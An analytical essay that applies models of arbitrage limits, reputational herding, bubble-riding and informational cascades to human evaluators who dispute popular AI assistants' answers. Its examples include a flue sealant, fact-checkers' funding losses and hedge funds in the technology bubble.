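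But suppose the foundation does judge evaluators by how often they agree with popular AI systems. It then judges the testers' work by the answer they are disputing, just as an investor values an arbitrageur's position at the wrong market price. The measure still has some merit, because it costs almost nothing and the assistants are right on most questions, so a group that often contradicts them is probably doing bad work.

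Say the foundation starts out 80% confident that the testers are competent. It expects a competent group to contradict every popular assistant on 5% of the products it tests, and an incompetent group to do so on 30%. The testers then report that the sealant fails. On that evidence alone, the foundation's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 40%

If the assistants improve enough that a competent group would contradict them on only 1% of products, the same report lowers the foundation's confidence to 12%. Better assistants make fewer mistakes, but anyone who catches one of the remaining mistakes is less likely to be believed, even though the foundation reasons correctly in both cases.

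The foundation can avoid this if it has another way to check. Shleifer and Vishny assume that investors can't judge the arbitrageur's reasons, which fits the sealant badly because someone from the foundation can come and watch the oven. The assumption fits much better when an evaluator reports that an assistant's medical advice does harm over several years, or that its legal summaries leave out something only a specialist would miss. Funders of such work have to rely more on the evaluator's reputation, which may depend partly on agreeing with the assistants.

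The fixed end date doesn't carry over. Nobody knows when a fire would happen, so the foundation can't tell a group that is early from a group that is wrong. Shleifer and Vishny estimate that buying cheap, unfashionable shares beats the market in only about 60% of single years, but much more reliably over five years. Traders without a long record tend to avoid the strategy for that reason. Evaluators with short grants have a similar reason to prefer questions that will be settled before the grant runs out.

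It is also less clear that the testers' withdrawal makes the error worse. Arbitrageurs who sell push the price down directly, but if the testers close after persuading hardly anyone, contractors will go on using the sealant much as before. The loss comes later, when a fire happens and nobody has the measurements or knows how to repeat them.

Success can also attract backing. If the noise traders in the example recover at date 2, the arbitrageurs' money grows from 0.2 to 0.227. Similarly, if the testers have an early, visible success with another product, the foundation may give them more money and be more patient about the sealant. Shleifer and Vishny expect investors to withdraw less money from established funds than from new ones after a bad year. The same is probably true of support for evaluators, which would put a new group whose first major finding contradicts everyone in the worst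 position.

### Agreeing to protect a reputation

An overseer who expects to lose support for disagreeing can keep it by agreeing. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that a manager who cares about her reputation may ignore her own information and copy another manager's decision, which economists call reputational herding.

In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either able or not, and neither knows which. Able managers get useful information and the others get noise. Employers see both decisions, later learn whether the investment was good, and then judge how able each manager is. The important assumption is that "smart agents observe a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*), so able managers tend to be right or wrong together.

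Suppose two experts report on the sealant, one after the other. Half of all experts are able. The able ones all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and the rest are in effect tossing a coin. At the start, the sealant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The first expert says it is safe, but the second expert's evidence suggests that it isn't. She doesn't know whether either of them is able, so his report and her evidence cancel out, and she still thinks the sealant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

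If her clients expect her to report honestly, this is how likely they will think it is that she is able, once they know the truth:

| | She turns out to be right | She turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She agreed with the first expert | 65% | 46% |
| She disagreed | 53% | 13% |

She can expect an average of 56% if she agrees and 33% if she disagrees, so she will say that the sealant is safe. Disagreement counts against her even when she is right, because two able experts would have seen the same evidence, so the clients can infer that at least one of the two isn't able. When both are wrong, the clients can blame misleading evidence that would have fooled any able expert. If the clients never learn the truth, they can judge her only by whether she agreed, and her choice is between 60% and 33%. A lack of settlement events therefore makes agreeing even more attractive.

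Once experts behave like this, the second report contains no information. The clients have paid for two opinions and received the first one twice.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able people to share evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that this is true only in a special case. In the sealant example, if the able experts' evidence were independent, the second expert would be indifferent between agreeing and disagreeing, but only because the sealant was equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start. If everyone had initially thought it 60% likely to be safe, she would still think it 60% likely after the two opinions cancelled out. Saying "safe" would then give her a better chance of being right and looking able. Ottaviani and Sørensen also find that with a long enough line of experts, herding is certain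 to begin whatever people believed at the start.

Popular assistants could play the same role as the first expert. An evaluator who knows that her clients are aware of the answer every assistant gives about the sealant has the same reason to agree with it. Unlike in the case of the testers who lost their grant, nobody hears an objection. An outsider who sees several evaluators endorse the assistants' answer may count each endorsement as independent support.

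*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which people with a high reputation herd less, because they are more confident in their own information and a bad outcome does them less harm. This differs from what earlier research predicted. If the model is right, a well-known laboratory would be best placed to dispute the sealant, even if the five unknown testers have equally good measurements.

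### How fact-checkers lost funding

Like the testers, fact-checking organisations investigate claims that many people believe and rely on others to pay for the work. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. In 2025, revenue fell at 45% of them and 38% cut full-time staff, whereas 15% had reported staff cuts the year before. Some 67% described their finances as vulnerable, and another 9% described theirs as in crisis.

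Many fact-checking organisations depended heavily on one funder. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, paid independent organisations to check posts on its platforms. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted nearly 160 projects in the programme, about a third of all those active in the world. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States. Meta's average share of fact-checkers' revenue worldwide fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, and TikTok's fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. By then 57% of organisations relied on a single source for at least half their income.

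Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted more than 30 fact-checking projects that stopped in 2025 and only 10 that started. One that stopped, Logically Facts in Ireland, had lost its revenue from both Meta and TikTok. Still, most projects survived. Ryan counted 437 in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but up from about 180 at the end of 2016.

When Meta stopped funding fact-checkers, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a reason that suggests he thought they were wrong. Sanders (2025), in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers*, quotes him as saying that they were "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Hammer (2025), in *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*, reports that he also complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship".

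Sanders, who has an interest in the matter as editor of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, points out that he offered no examples or data. Stray and Sneider (2025), in *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, think the motive was political, but add that the programme never achieved much trust or scale. If they are right, Meta had reason to be disappointed with it, though a lack of trust doesn't show that the fact-checks were wrong.

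Other losses had little to do with accuracy. The International Fact-Checking Network also blames the end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, for cuts to media funding in much of the world. An organisation in Africa or Eastern Europe could lose money this way even if nobody doubted its work.

The evidence therefore supports only part of Shleifer and Vishny's account. Overseers who depend on a few funders can lose their backing whether or not they are right. In the model, funders withdraw at the same time from everyone who follows the same strategy, and Meta ended its programme for all its American partners together. But funders in the model leave because they are trying to judge skill from results, while politics and a general cut in foreign aid probably explain more of what happened to fact-checkers. Audiences don't seem to have turned against fact-checkers, since 62% of the organisations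 said their audiences grew in 2025.

An AI evaluator that gets most of its money from one foundation, or its access from one AI company, could lose that support in the same way. Convincing the funder that the evaluator's findings are correct would help only if the funder was leaving because it doubted them. A funder whose own product is being evaluated, as Meta's was, may have other reasons to leave.

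On Instagram, Meta then brought in Community Notes, which lets ordinary users add corrections to posts. The results bear on Shleifer and Vishny's claim that outsiders rarely replace specialists who leave. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had found to be false or misleading since April 2025. Only 3.0% of them carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X, which has a similar but older system. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines.

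Meta replies that users now label twice as many posts a day as the American fact-checkers did, and that the programme needs time. Both claims may be true. The new volunteers could be correcting many errors but few of those that AFP had looked into. Such a system would probably handle a sealant badly, since few people would think of checking it.

Fact-checkers covered fewer topics in 2025. The proportion that checked claims about climate science fell from 75% to 56%, and every other topic on the survey's list declined as well. The International Fact-Checking Network can't say whether fact-checkers ran short of money or narrowed their work on purpose. The proportion that collaborated with other organisations at least once a month rose from 35% to 58%. A group that can't rely on its funders has good reason to look for allies, but allies help with a disputed finding only if they are willing to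 speak up at the same time.

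## Knowing of an error and waiting for others to act

The testers' obvious allies are the insurer and the university laboratory that share their suspicion about the sealant. Even if all three have secure funding and together have more than enough influence to get the assistants' answer changed, they may not act for years, each waiting to see what the others do.

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) describes a market where informed traders know an asset is overpriced but wait for others to act. Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs fail because they run out of money, but these traders never do. They are patient and don't mind risk, yet the bubble grows even though together they could bring the price down to fundamental value at any time.

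### Why informed traders ride a bubble

The model starts with good news, such as a new technology that makes companies more valuable. Share prices grow at a rate *g*, higher than the interest rate *r*, and for a while the companies' prospects justify this. At a random time, *t*₀, the prospects stop keeping up. Enthusiasts don't notice and keep buying, so the price still grows at *g* and a growing share of it is bubble. A constant λ sets how soon *t*₀ is likely to come. If λ is 0.1, *t*₀ has about a one in ten chance of arriving each year.

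Informed traders notice the problem one after another, at an even pace, over a period η. A trader who notices it can't tell whether she is among the first or the last. The bubble bursts when a proportion κ of the informed traders have sold, because the enthusiasts can't absorb more shares than that. If that proportion never sells, the bubble bursts by itself once it makes up a proportion *B* of the price.

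A trader who keeps her shares earns *g* − *r* more than she would by selling and collecting interest. If the bubble bursts first, she loses the bubble part of the price. She should therefore sell once

perceived chance of a crash per year > (*g* − *r*) ÷ (bubble as a proportion of the price)

In an invented example, the price grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the interest rate, and a crash would wipe out half of it. She should hold on until she puts the chance of a crash above 40% a year, or about 3.3% a month. At that point, another month in the market earns her 1.7% more than interest would, which equals her expected loss from a 3.3% chance of losing half her money.

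Now let *B* be 0.5, λ 0.1, η four years and κ 75%. A trader who has just noticed the bubble puts the chance of a crash at 34% a year. The longer she waits, the closer the end must be, and after about seven months her estimate reaches 40% and she sells. All the others reason the same way, each starting from the day they noticed:

| Years since *t*₀ | Bubble as share of price | Informed traders who know | Informed traders who have sold |
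|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 45% | 75% | 60% |
| 3.47 | 50% | 87% | 72% |

The bubble reaches its maximum size and bursts after 3.47 years, with the sellers still three percentage points short of the 75% needed to end it sooner. It would have burst on the same day if no informed trader had sold. For more than five months before then, enough traders had known about the bubble to end it by selling.

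About 15% of the informed traders knew of the error but held on too long. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, did the same in the late 1990s, when he and many other hedge fund managers held technology shares. Abreu and Brunnermeier report that he knew the shares were overpriced but expected the boom to last a little longer: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

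For the informed traders, failing to coordinate is "a blessing rather than a curse", because as a group they profit from it at the enthusiasts' expense.

The usual argument that bubbles can't last has no effect in the example. It works backwards from the end. If everyone knows when the crash will come, everyone sells the day before, so the crash comes a day early, so everyone sells the day before that, and the bubble never starts. In the example, if nobody else sells, the bubble lasts 3.47 years and a trader's best plan is to wait seven months after noticing it. If everyone follows that plan, the share of traders who have sold reaches 75% after 3.59 years, too late to bring the crash forward, so nobody has a reason to sell sooner.

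The reasoning has more effect if only half the informed traders are needed to burst the bubble. Waiting seven months would then bring the crash forward to about 2.6 years, so each trader would rather wait four months, which brings it forward again. But an earlier crash is smaller and less worth avoiding, so this process slows and stops when traders wait about three months. The bubble then lasts 2.25 years and grows to 36% of the price.

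### Knowing what other people know

In the first example, 75% of the informed traders know about the bubble after three years. It would take six years for 75% of them to know that 75% know. A trader who has just noticed the bubble may be the first, so she has to wait three years before she can be sure that 75% have noticed. The trader who brings the total to 75% notices in year three, so she can't be sure until year six, and the bubble has burst long before then.

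Knowledge is shared when everyone has it, and common when everyone also knows that everyone has it, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end. In the model, each further step takes another three years, so the traders never reach common knowledge while the bubble lasts.

The insurer and the laboratory are in a similar position. The insurer's engineer has seen the seal fail but doesn't know whether the laboratory has tested it. Even if she hears that it has, she can't assume the laboratory is counting on her support, because it may not know what she saw. If a trade magazine then prints a reader's letter about flue seals that failed in the heat, neither learns anything about the sealant from it. But each subscribes to the magazine and knows that the other does, so each can now expect the other to be thinking about the same problem.

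A letter like this is a synchronising event, meaning public news that lets informed parties act at the same time, whether or not it adds much information. To isolate the effect, Abreu and Brunnermeier add news to their model that contains no information about the share's value. Suppose the bubble bursts once half the informed traders sell, and all of them treat the news as a signal to sell. If the news arrives 25 months after *t*₀, 52% of them know about the bubble. They all sell, and the price collapses in response to uninformative news.

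If the news arrives after 18 months, only 37.5% of the informed traders know about the bubble. They sell, but the bubble survives. They infer that fewer than half of the informed traders have noticed it and that it will last a while longer, so even those who sold before the news buy their shares back. A failed attack therefore temporarily strengthens the bubble. A joint statement about the sealant could backfire in the same way if it came too early, because its signatories would learn how few people agreed with them.

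In the model, a public event can set off a crash only if traders didn't expect it and agree that it matters. An expected date makes no difference, because traders could already have planned around it. As for which news matters, Abreu and Brunnermeier observe that trade figures moved share prices in the 1980s, but that in the late 1990s traders ignored them and reacted to the remarks of Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. If everyone else ignores an event, each trader is right to ignore it too. The theory can therefore explain why minor news sometimes sets off a crash, but it can't predict which news will. This makes it hard to test against history, since some news precedes almost every crash.

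The waiting is easier to test. In *Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008), volunteers in groups of six played a version of the model, which ended once three players had sold. They delayed selling in every version of the game, and delayed longer when news of the overpricing spread slowly. A later replication, *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, found the same pattern, but people sold sooner than the theory predicts. They waited longer with repetition, which brought them closer to the prediction.

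### Imitation that hides evidence

Abreu and Brunnermeier's informed traders are certain that the price is wrong. Overseers are often unsure, which gives them good reason to look at what others have decided. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can go wrong through an informational cascade, in which it makes sense for each person to copy those who went before, regardless of her own evidence.

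Suppose reviewers decide one after another whether to approve the sealant, which is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each runs a small test that gives the right answer 75% of the time. They can see earlier decisions but not earlier test results. The first reviewer follows his test. If the second reviewer's test agrees with his decision, she makes the same one. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and she tosses a coin.

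If the first two reviewers approve the sealant, the third will approve it too, even if it fails her own safety test, because given all the evidence she still puts the chance that it is safe at 58%. The fourth reviewer learns nothing new from her approval, so he is in the same position, and so is everyone after him.

If the sealant is unsafe, the first two reviewers set off a mistaken cascade 16% of the time, and the chance rises to 19% when cascades that start later are included. In a mistaken cascade of 1,000 reviewers, about 750 hold a test result showing that the sealant is unsafe. Pooling all the results would leave no real doubt that it is unsafe, but everyone can see only the approvals.

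Unlike in reputational herding, nobody here cares how they look. Each reviewer honestly thinks that approval is the better bet.

A slightly better-informed first reviewer can make later reviewers' judgments worse. If his test is right 76% of the time and everyone else's is slightly less accurate, the second reviewer should follow him whatever her own test shows, and then the whole line depends on one result. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that everyone from the third person onwards would be better off if the first were slightly less accurate than the rest. A popular AI assistant can have the same effect. A contractor who knows that it is right more often than he is has good reason to follow it, but then others never learn what he noticed about the sealant. AI agents that read each other's answers may also defer in this way.

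Cascades break easily, though, because they rest on little evidence. Only the first two decisions about the sealant contained any information, however many reviewers have approved it. A single public test result against it, even one slightly less reliable than the reviewers' own tests, is enough to make the next reviewer rely on her own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, the chance of ending up in the correct cascade is 81% without public information. It rises to 86% with an average of one public result for every 1,000 people, and to 98% with ten.

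They cite a village in New Mexico where the proportion of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% within two years. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. This shows that a popular choice can collapse quickly, but it isn't clear that imitation was responsible, since the growers could have found out about the taste by eating the corn.

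One public test can break a cascade only if people also realise how little evidence supports the consensus. The reviewers in the model work this out correctly, but a contractor who believes that millions of users have each checked the assistant's answer will give a single contrary test very little weight.

### What an overseer gains by keeping quiet

An informed trader who waits makes money as the bubble grows, and some overseers are in a fairly similar position. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year testing products built on a popular assistant, and expects to lose this income if she disputes the assistant's answers. If someone else exposes the error first, she expects to lose $500,000 of future business, because her clients will ask why she missed it. Under Abreu and Brunnermeier's rule, she keeps quiet until the chance that someone else will expose the error is above 40% a year. A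 developer who sells a boiler-maintenance app built on the assistant has much the same incentive, and it gets stronger as the assistant becomes more popular.

A newspaper mostly has the opposite incentive, since it gains by publishing first. If its reporter hears that a rival is asking about flue sealant, she will want to publish this week.

The five testers don't profit from staying silent, but they lose something by speaking up. The closest model is in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002), where the error doesn't grow and the only benefit of waiting is saving money. A trader wants her bet in place when the correction comes, but doesn't want to pay borrowing fees and other running costs for years before then. She should place it once the chance of a correction per year, multiplied by the size of the error, exceeds the yearly cost.

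If the price is wrong by 10%, with λ still at 0.1 and η still at four years, it at first takes 75% of the informed traders to correct it. This share falls steadily to zero over ten years as the mistaken traders lose confidence.

| Yearly cost of the bet | How long each trader waits | How long the error lasts | Traders who know by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | No time at all | 2.3 years | 58% |
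| 5% | 4 months | 2.6 years | 64% |
| 6% | 2.1 years | 3.9 years | 98% |

A small increase in cost causes a long delay because each trader's waiting gives the others a reason to wait. In the last row, nearly everyone knows about the error before the correction happens. Larger errors don't last as long because traders gain more from being in position for the correction.

An overseer who reports an error spends time defending her finding and annoys clients until people accept it. Her reward is the credit for having spoken before the correction. If only those who spoke before it get credit, and the dispute is unpleasant, the best time to speak is shortly before everyone else does. An overseer who would be just as happy for someone else to get the credit doesn't fit this model very well.

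Silence can also protect an overseer's methods. *Deliberate Limits to Arbitrage* (Makarov and Plantin, 2012) studies traders who could exploit every pricing error if they pooled their money, but who sometimes prefer to work alone with too little. Explaining a trade gives it away, as it did for the arbitrageur who needed a bank's money, and here it also teaches the partner how to find the next one. Traders are most tempted to keep quiet about trades that take a moderate time to pay off, and least tempted with one-off ideas. If this carries over, the testers have no reason to be secretive about the sealant, but a firm with a private technique for finding errors in AI systems might say very little about any error it finds.

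Some evidence suggests that traders are less secretive than this. Gray (2008), in *Information Exchange and the Limits of Arbitrage*, interviewed hedge fund managers and found that they often exchange ideas at conferences, in private online clubs and on monthly calls. Gray argues that they do this because a manager who knows several good trades can spread her money among them, and is then less likely to suffer a single large loss that drives her investors away. Evaluators who share findings could benefit similarly, because none of them would have to stake its reputation on one dispute. Gray also warns that funds that share ideas tend to lose money at the same time.

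An overseer that gains nothing from silence faces only the coordination problem. Suppose speaking up alone would harm the insurer by 10 units, while speaking up together with the laboratory would benefit it by 5 units. The insurer will speak only if it thinks the laboratory is more than two-thirds likely to join in. If the laboratory reasons the same way, both may stay silent even though each is certain that the seal fails.

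But the insurer and the laboratory have a much easier problem than the traders. If traders agree to sell on Friday, each has a reason to sell on Thursday and get a better price. The insurer is afraid of acting before the laboratory does, so the two can agree on a date and keep to it. One phone call might be enough, if one of them is willing to admit its doubts to someone who may not share them.

Overseers are also worse off than traders because their private actions may never correct an AI's answer, however many people take them. A trader who sells protects herself and helps bring down the price, while an insurer that quietly stops covering buildings with the sealant protects itself without changing the assistants' answer. Even if every informed contractor in the country switched to another product, the assistants might go on recommending the old one to everybody else.

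### When one publication is enough

Still, fewer people may have to act than the comparison with trading suggests. A trader's sale moves the price only in proportion to its size, and nobody else can see the reasons for it. But only one informed person needs to speak up if they publish a proof that others can repeat. If the testers describe exactly how they heated the samples, any contractor with an oven can repeat the work, and so can the companies that run the assistants.

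Traders who publish their reasons do seem to move prices. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) examines 124 American campaigns between 2006 and 2011 in which small short sellers made their evidence public. They didn't have enough money to correct the prices themselves, so they tried to persuade shareholders to sell. Investors looked up the companies' official filings, many of them sold, and the share prices fell. *See it Say it Shorted* (2023) compares short sellers' announcements with the public notices that regulators require when a short position is large. The market reacts strongly to the announcements and only weakly to the notices, so the published argument appears to affect prices more than disclosure of the position does.

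In the 2002 paper, Abreu and Brunnermeier explain why announcements don't always work. A trader who has already bet against a price would like to announce that it is wrong, because a quicker correction saves her money. But a trader with no evidence could also profit from such an announcement if people believed it, so readers who know this will be sceptical. The testers have no bet, so readers have less reason to suspect them.

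Publication also has the advantage of being visible to everyone. In some of Brunnermeier and Morgan's games, players could see each other sell. They still hesitated at the start, but once one player had sold, the others followed immediately. If overseers behave the same way, almost all the delay comes from waiting for the first one to publish, and one group willing to go first could save the others years of waiting.

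All this depends on how easily other people can check the proof. Most readers may be unable to check a harder finding than the sealant's, such as slow harm from an assistant's medical advice. If only twenty specialists can follow the analysis, most of them have to accept it before anyone else can rely on it, and each may want to hear from the other nineteen before accepting it.

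## What financial bubbles show about informed minorities

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, informed traders know that an asset's price is too high but keep holding it for a while. If real traders do this, records of their holdings during a bubble should show it. Such records exist for the boom in American technology shares that ended in March 2000, because large investors had to report their shareholdings to the regulator every quarter.

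Even before the crash, people had good reason to think that these shares were overpriced. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, cite a calculation for several hundred internet companies. The companies' peak prices made sense only if their average earnings grew faster than those of some of the fastest-growing firms of the past, and investors also accepted a zero return for the next few decades.

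### What hedge funds did with technology shares

Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions, and they are free to sell short. Brunnermeier and Nagel studied them because they are probably the closest real-life match to the arbitrageurs of theory. They followed 53 managers from 1998 to 2000, chosen from lists published before 1998 to avoid studying only the winners. They defined technology shares as those of the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. These shares quadrupled in price in about two years, then lost more than half of their gains by the end of 2000.

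The hedge funds were more heavily invested in technology shares than other investors were. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, technology made up 31% of their shareholdings and 21% of the market. They had bought most heavily in the third quarter of 1999, when technology rose from 16% to 29% of their holdings but only from 14% to 17% of the market. Over the next five months, the price of technology shares nearly doubled.

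The quarterly reports list only the shares that a manager owns, so a manager could have owned technology shares and bet against others without the short sales appearing. To check for this, Brunnermeier and Nagel looked at how the funds' monthly returns moved with the market:

fund return = α + β × (market return) + γ × (technology return − market return) + error

Here α is a constant, β measures how closely the fund follows the market, and γ measures any extra exposure to technology. If short sales had cancelled out the funds' technology shares, γ would be zero or negative. The share of technology in a fund's net holdings, after subtracting short positions, is then

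*m* + (γ/β)(1 − *m*)

where *m* is technology's share of the market. For the five largest managers, β was 0.42 and γ was 0.17. With *m* at roughly 15%, this comes to 49%.

| Type of fund | β | γ | Technology as a share of net holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest managers | 0.42 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Funds that always hedge some of their shares | 0.45 | 0.15 | 44% |
| Funds that mostly just own shares | 0.74 | 0.16 | 34% |
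| Short-selling specialists | −1.00 | −0.43 | Not meaningful, as they owe more shares than they own |

Counting the short positions therefore makes the funds look more committed to technology. For example, if a fund owns $100 of shares, including $30 in technology, and sells short $60 of other shares, its net holdings are $40. Technology makes up 75% of those net holdings, compared with 30% of the shares the fund owns. The managers sold short mostly to protect themselves against a fall in the market as a whole.

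It is harder to show that the hedge fund managers knew the shares were overpriced. Brunnermeier and Nagel infer it from the timing of their trades. Of the 1,019 technology shares that peaked in 1999 or 2000, only 285 did so in the first quarter of 2000, so a manager could sell one share before it fell and buy another that was still rising. On average, the managers owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its share price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the quarter in which it did. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% in the following quarter, while copying their other holdings gained almost nothing.

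This fits managers who knew about the bubble and planned to get out in time, but it also fits managers who saw nothing wrong with technology prices in general and were good at choosing technology companies. Twelve quarters is too short a period to rule out luck, either. Brunnermeier and Nagel call their work mainly descriptive, closer to a clinical study than a formal test of any theory.

Unlike the informed traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, the 53 managers almost certainly couldn't have burst the bubble by acting together. They held about 0.3% of American shares. The whole hedge fund industry managed between $150 billion and $200 billion at the start of 2000, while Nasdaq shares were worth more than $5 trillion. Brunnermeier and Nagel draw no conclusions about the managers' effect on prices. Informed investors waiting for each other can't explain why the bubble lasted unless much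 larger investors, such as pension funds, also knew about it and waited.

The holdings at least show that taking part in a boom is poor evidence of believing in it.If a firm builds products on a popular AI assistant, that is probably also poor evidence that the firm believes in the assistant.

### Tiger and Soros

A few large managers did refuse to buy. Julian Robertson had built Tiger Management into a $20 billion business. Euro2day's *Tiger Cub funds hit in tech-led stock slide* describes him as convinced that internet companies were dangerously overvalued. In 1999 he sold almost all of Tiger's remaining technology shares. The returns of Jaguar, Tiger's offshore fund, suggest that it also shorted some technology shares.

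Investors responded much as Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts. In October 1999 Tiger made them give six months' notice of withdrawals instead of three, but Jaguar still lost about 25% of its assets to withdrawals in the last quarter of the year. In March 2000 Robertson announced he was closing the business.

Robertson gave up shortly after the bubble peaked. The Nasdaq peaked on 10 March, and he wrote to his investors on 30 March. Accounts differ on the order, and Brunnermeier and Nagel give both versions. They write that he gave up "just when prices of technology stocks started to tumble" and, a sentence later, that it was just before the peak. He was already being proved right, but after less than three weeks of falling prices nobody could be sure of that.

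George Soros's firm instead bought technology shares. Druckenmiller, who ran its Quantum Fund, had bet on a crash in early 1999 and lost money. In the third quarter the firm raised technology from less than 20% of its shareholdings to about 60%. The fund then did well and attracted new money, but it still owned many technology shares when they began to fall, and investors withdrew. Investors therefore left Robertson for being too early and Soros for being too late, as one would expect if they could see a fund's results but couldn't judge its reasons. Brunnermeier and Nagel note that Soros fared better than Robertson.

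This comparison covers just two firms, the only ones among the five largest for which Brunnermeier and Nagel could work out complete monthly flows. Tiger's investors had other reasons for doubt, since Robertson had lost heavily on the Japanese yen in 1998 and on a large stake in the airline US Airways. Refusing technology shares also did not always force a firm to close. Omega Advisors, another of the five, held a portfolio similar to Tiger's and continued to manage outside money until 2018.

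### Riding bubbles in 1720 and 2007

In 1720, shares in the South Sea Company, which had taken over much of the British government's debt, rose more than sevenfold in about six months and then collapsed. Temin and Voth studied the trades of Hoare's Bank, a young London bank with no outside investors to answer to, in *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (2004). They argue that the bank knew the shares were overpriced, bought them anyway and made a profit.

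*Riding the South Sea bubble* uses the daily trading records of Hoare's bank to argue that neither restrictions on short selling nor conflicts between investors and managers held it back. The bank could have stayed out or bet against the shares, but it chose to ride the bubble. Temin and Voth conclude that rational investors may attack a bubble only when some event lets them act together. Although it is only one bank, Hoare's is better evidence for Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory than the hedge funds are, because running out of outside investors' money can't explain what it did.

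Riding a bubble also looks much easier in the records of someone who got out in time. Braggion's *Credit Provision and Stock Trading*, a study of every transaction in the shares of three major British companies in 1720, found that people who had borrowed to invest tended to buy after prices had risen. They also subscribed to overvalued shares and lost large sums. Isaac Newton was sceptical enough to sell his South Sea shares, and he would look like a correct sceptic if his records had stopped in early June. But *Financial History* (2018) describes how he apparently bought back in a few weeks later at about twice the price, and kept buying until just before the collapse.

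Liang and Zhang studied a much larger sample of 5,617 modern hedge funds between 1994 and 2013. Quantpedia's *Do Hedge Funds Ride Market Irrationality or Bet Against It* summarises their work. They used an index of consumer confidence to measure irrationality and tested whether each fund had more money in the stock market when confidence was high. About 20% of funds clearly did, which they call riding, and 4.6% clearly did the opposite. That 4.6% is no more than chance would produce, since about 5% of funds would pass their statistical threshold by luck. The riders also did better afterwards, by 4.4% a year after adjusting for risk.

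But the hedge funds rode the run-up to 2000 and not the one to 2007, when they should have ridden both if informed traders always ride bubbles. This may be because the later bubble was mainly in houses and mortgages, while Liang and Zhang's measure concerns shares. Consumer confidence is also a crude measure of irrationality, because people are often confident when the economy is doing well and higher share prices are justified. So the study suggests that hedge funds rarely bet against popular enthusiasm, but it doesn't show what they knew about house prices.

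### Insiders who shared the mistake

American house prices doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%. The people best placed to recognize the housing bubble were probably those who turned mortgages into bonds and traded them. After the crash, many people assumed that they had seen it coming and kept quiet because the business paid so well.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied what mortgage-bond employees believed about the housing market by looking at their own homes. An employee has every reason to be careful with her own house, whatever her bonus encourages her to say at work. The researchers picked 400 mid-level managers from the list of people who attended the industry's main conference in 2006, and used public records to trace every home that each had owned since 2000. They compared the managers with 400 analysts who covered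 other industries' shares, many of whom also earned large bonuses in the boom, and with 400 lawyers of similar age living in similar places.

An insider who foresaw the crash might have sold her home before it. But moving is expensive and nobody can time a crash precisely, so Cheng and colleagues also tested whether insiders avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive homes between 2004 and 2006, which is a weaker test. They divided the number of purchases each year by the number of people who could have made one, so that people who did nothing were counted too. If 300 members of a group own a home and 15 of them buy a second one in a year, the rate is 5%.

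The insiders failed both tests. They were more likely than the others to buy a second home or trade up, especially in Southern California, where the boom was bigger than in New York. Their property investments did significantly worse overall. Those who worked for the firms that sold the bonds did particularly badly, although they are the people usually accused of knowing about the bubble. Between 2007 and 2009, many insiders also sold homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests that they hadn't expected their incomes to fall either.

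Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the managers' other finances, so some may have owned an expensive house while betting against housing through other investments, though they point out that such bets were difficult and costly. The managers also weren't subprime borrowers themselves, so their homes show little about what they thought of the riskiest loans. A bigger limitation for questions about correct minorities is that the study compares averages. If 20 of the 400 had foreseen the crash and sold, the averages could easily have failed to show it.

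Even so, the finding qualifies the technology case. Hedge funds may have recognized the technology bubble and ridden it, while most mortgage specialists seem not to have recognized the housing bubble. From outside, the two groups would have looked much the same. The difference matters for AI overseers because no amount of support helps an evaluator who believes the wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues' method might carry over. For example, one could ask the sealant maker's engineers what they use on their own boilers to find out whether they trust the sealant above 200 degrees.

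### When short sellers win

A few well-documented cases can't show how often the costs of arbitrage keep prices wrong, so economists look at anomalies, patterns in which one group of shares reliably earns more than another without being obviously riskier. An investor can try to profit by buying the first group and selling the second short. If the costs of arbitrage explain why an anomaly survives, reducing those costs should weaken it.

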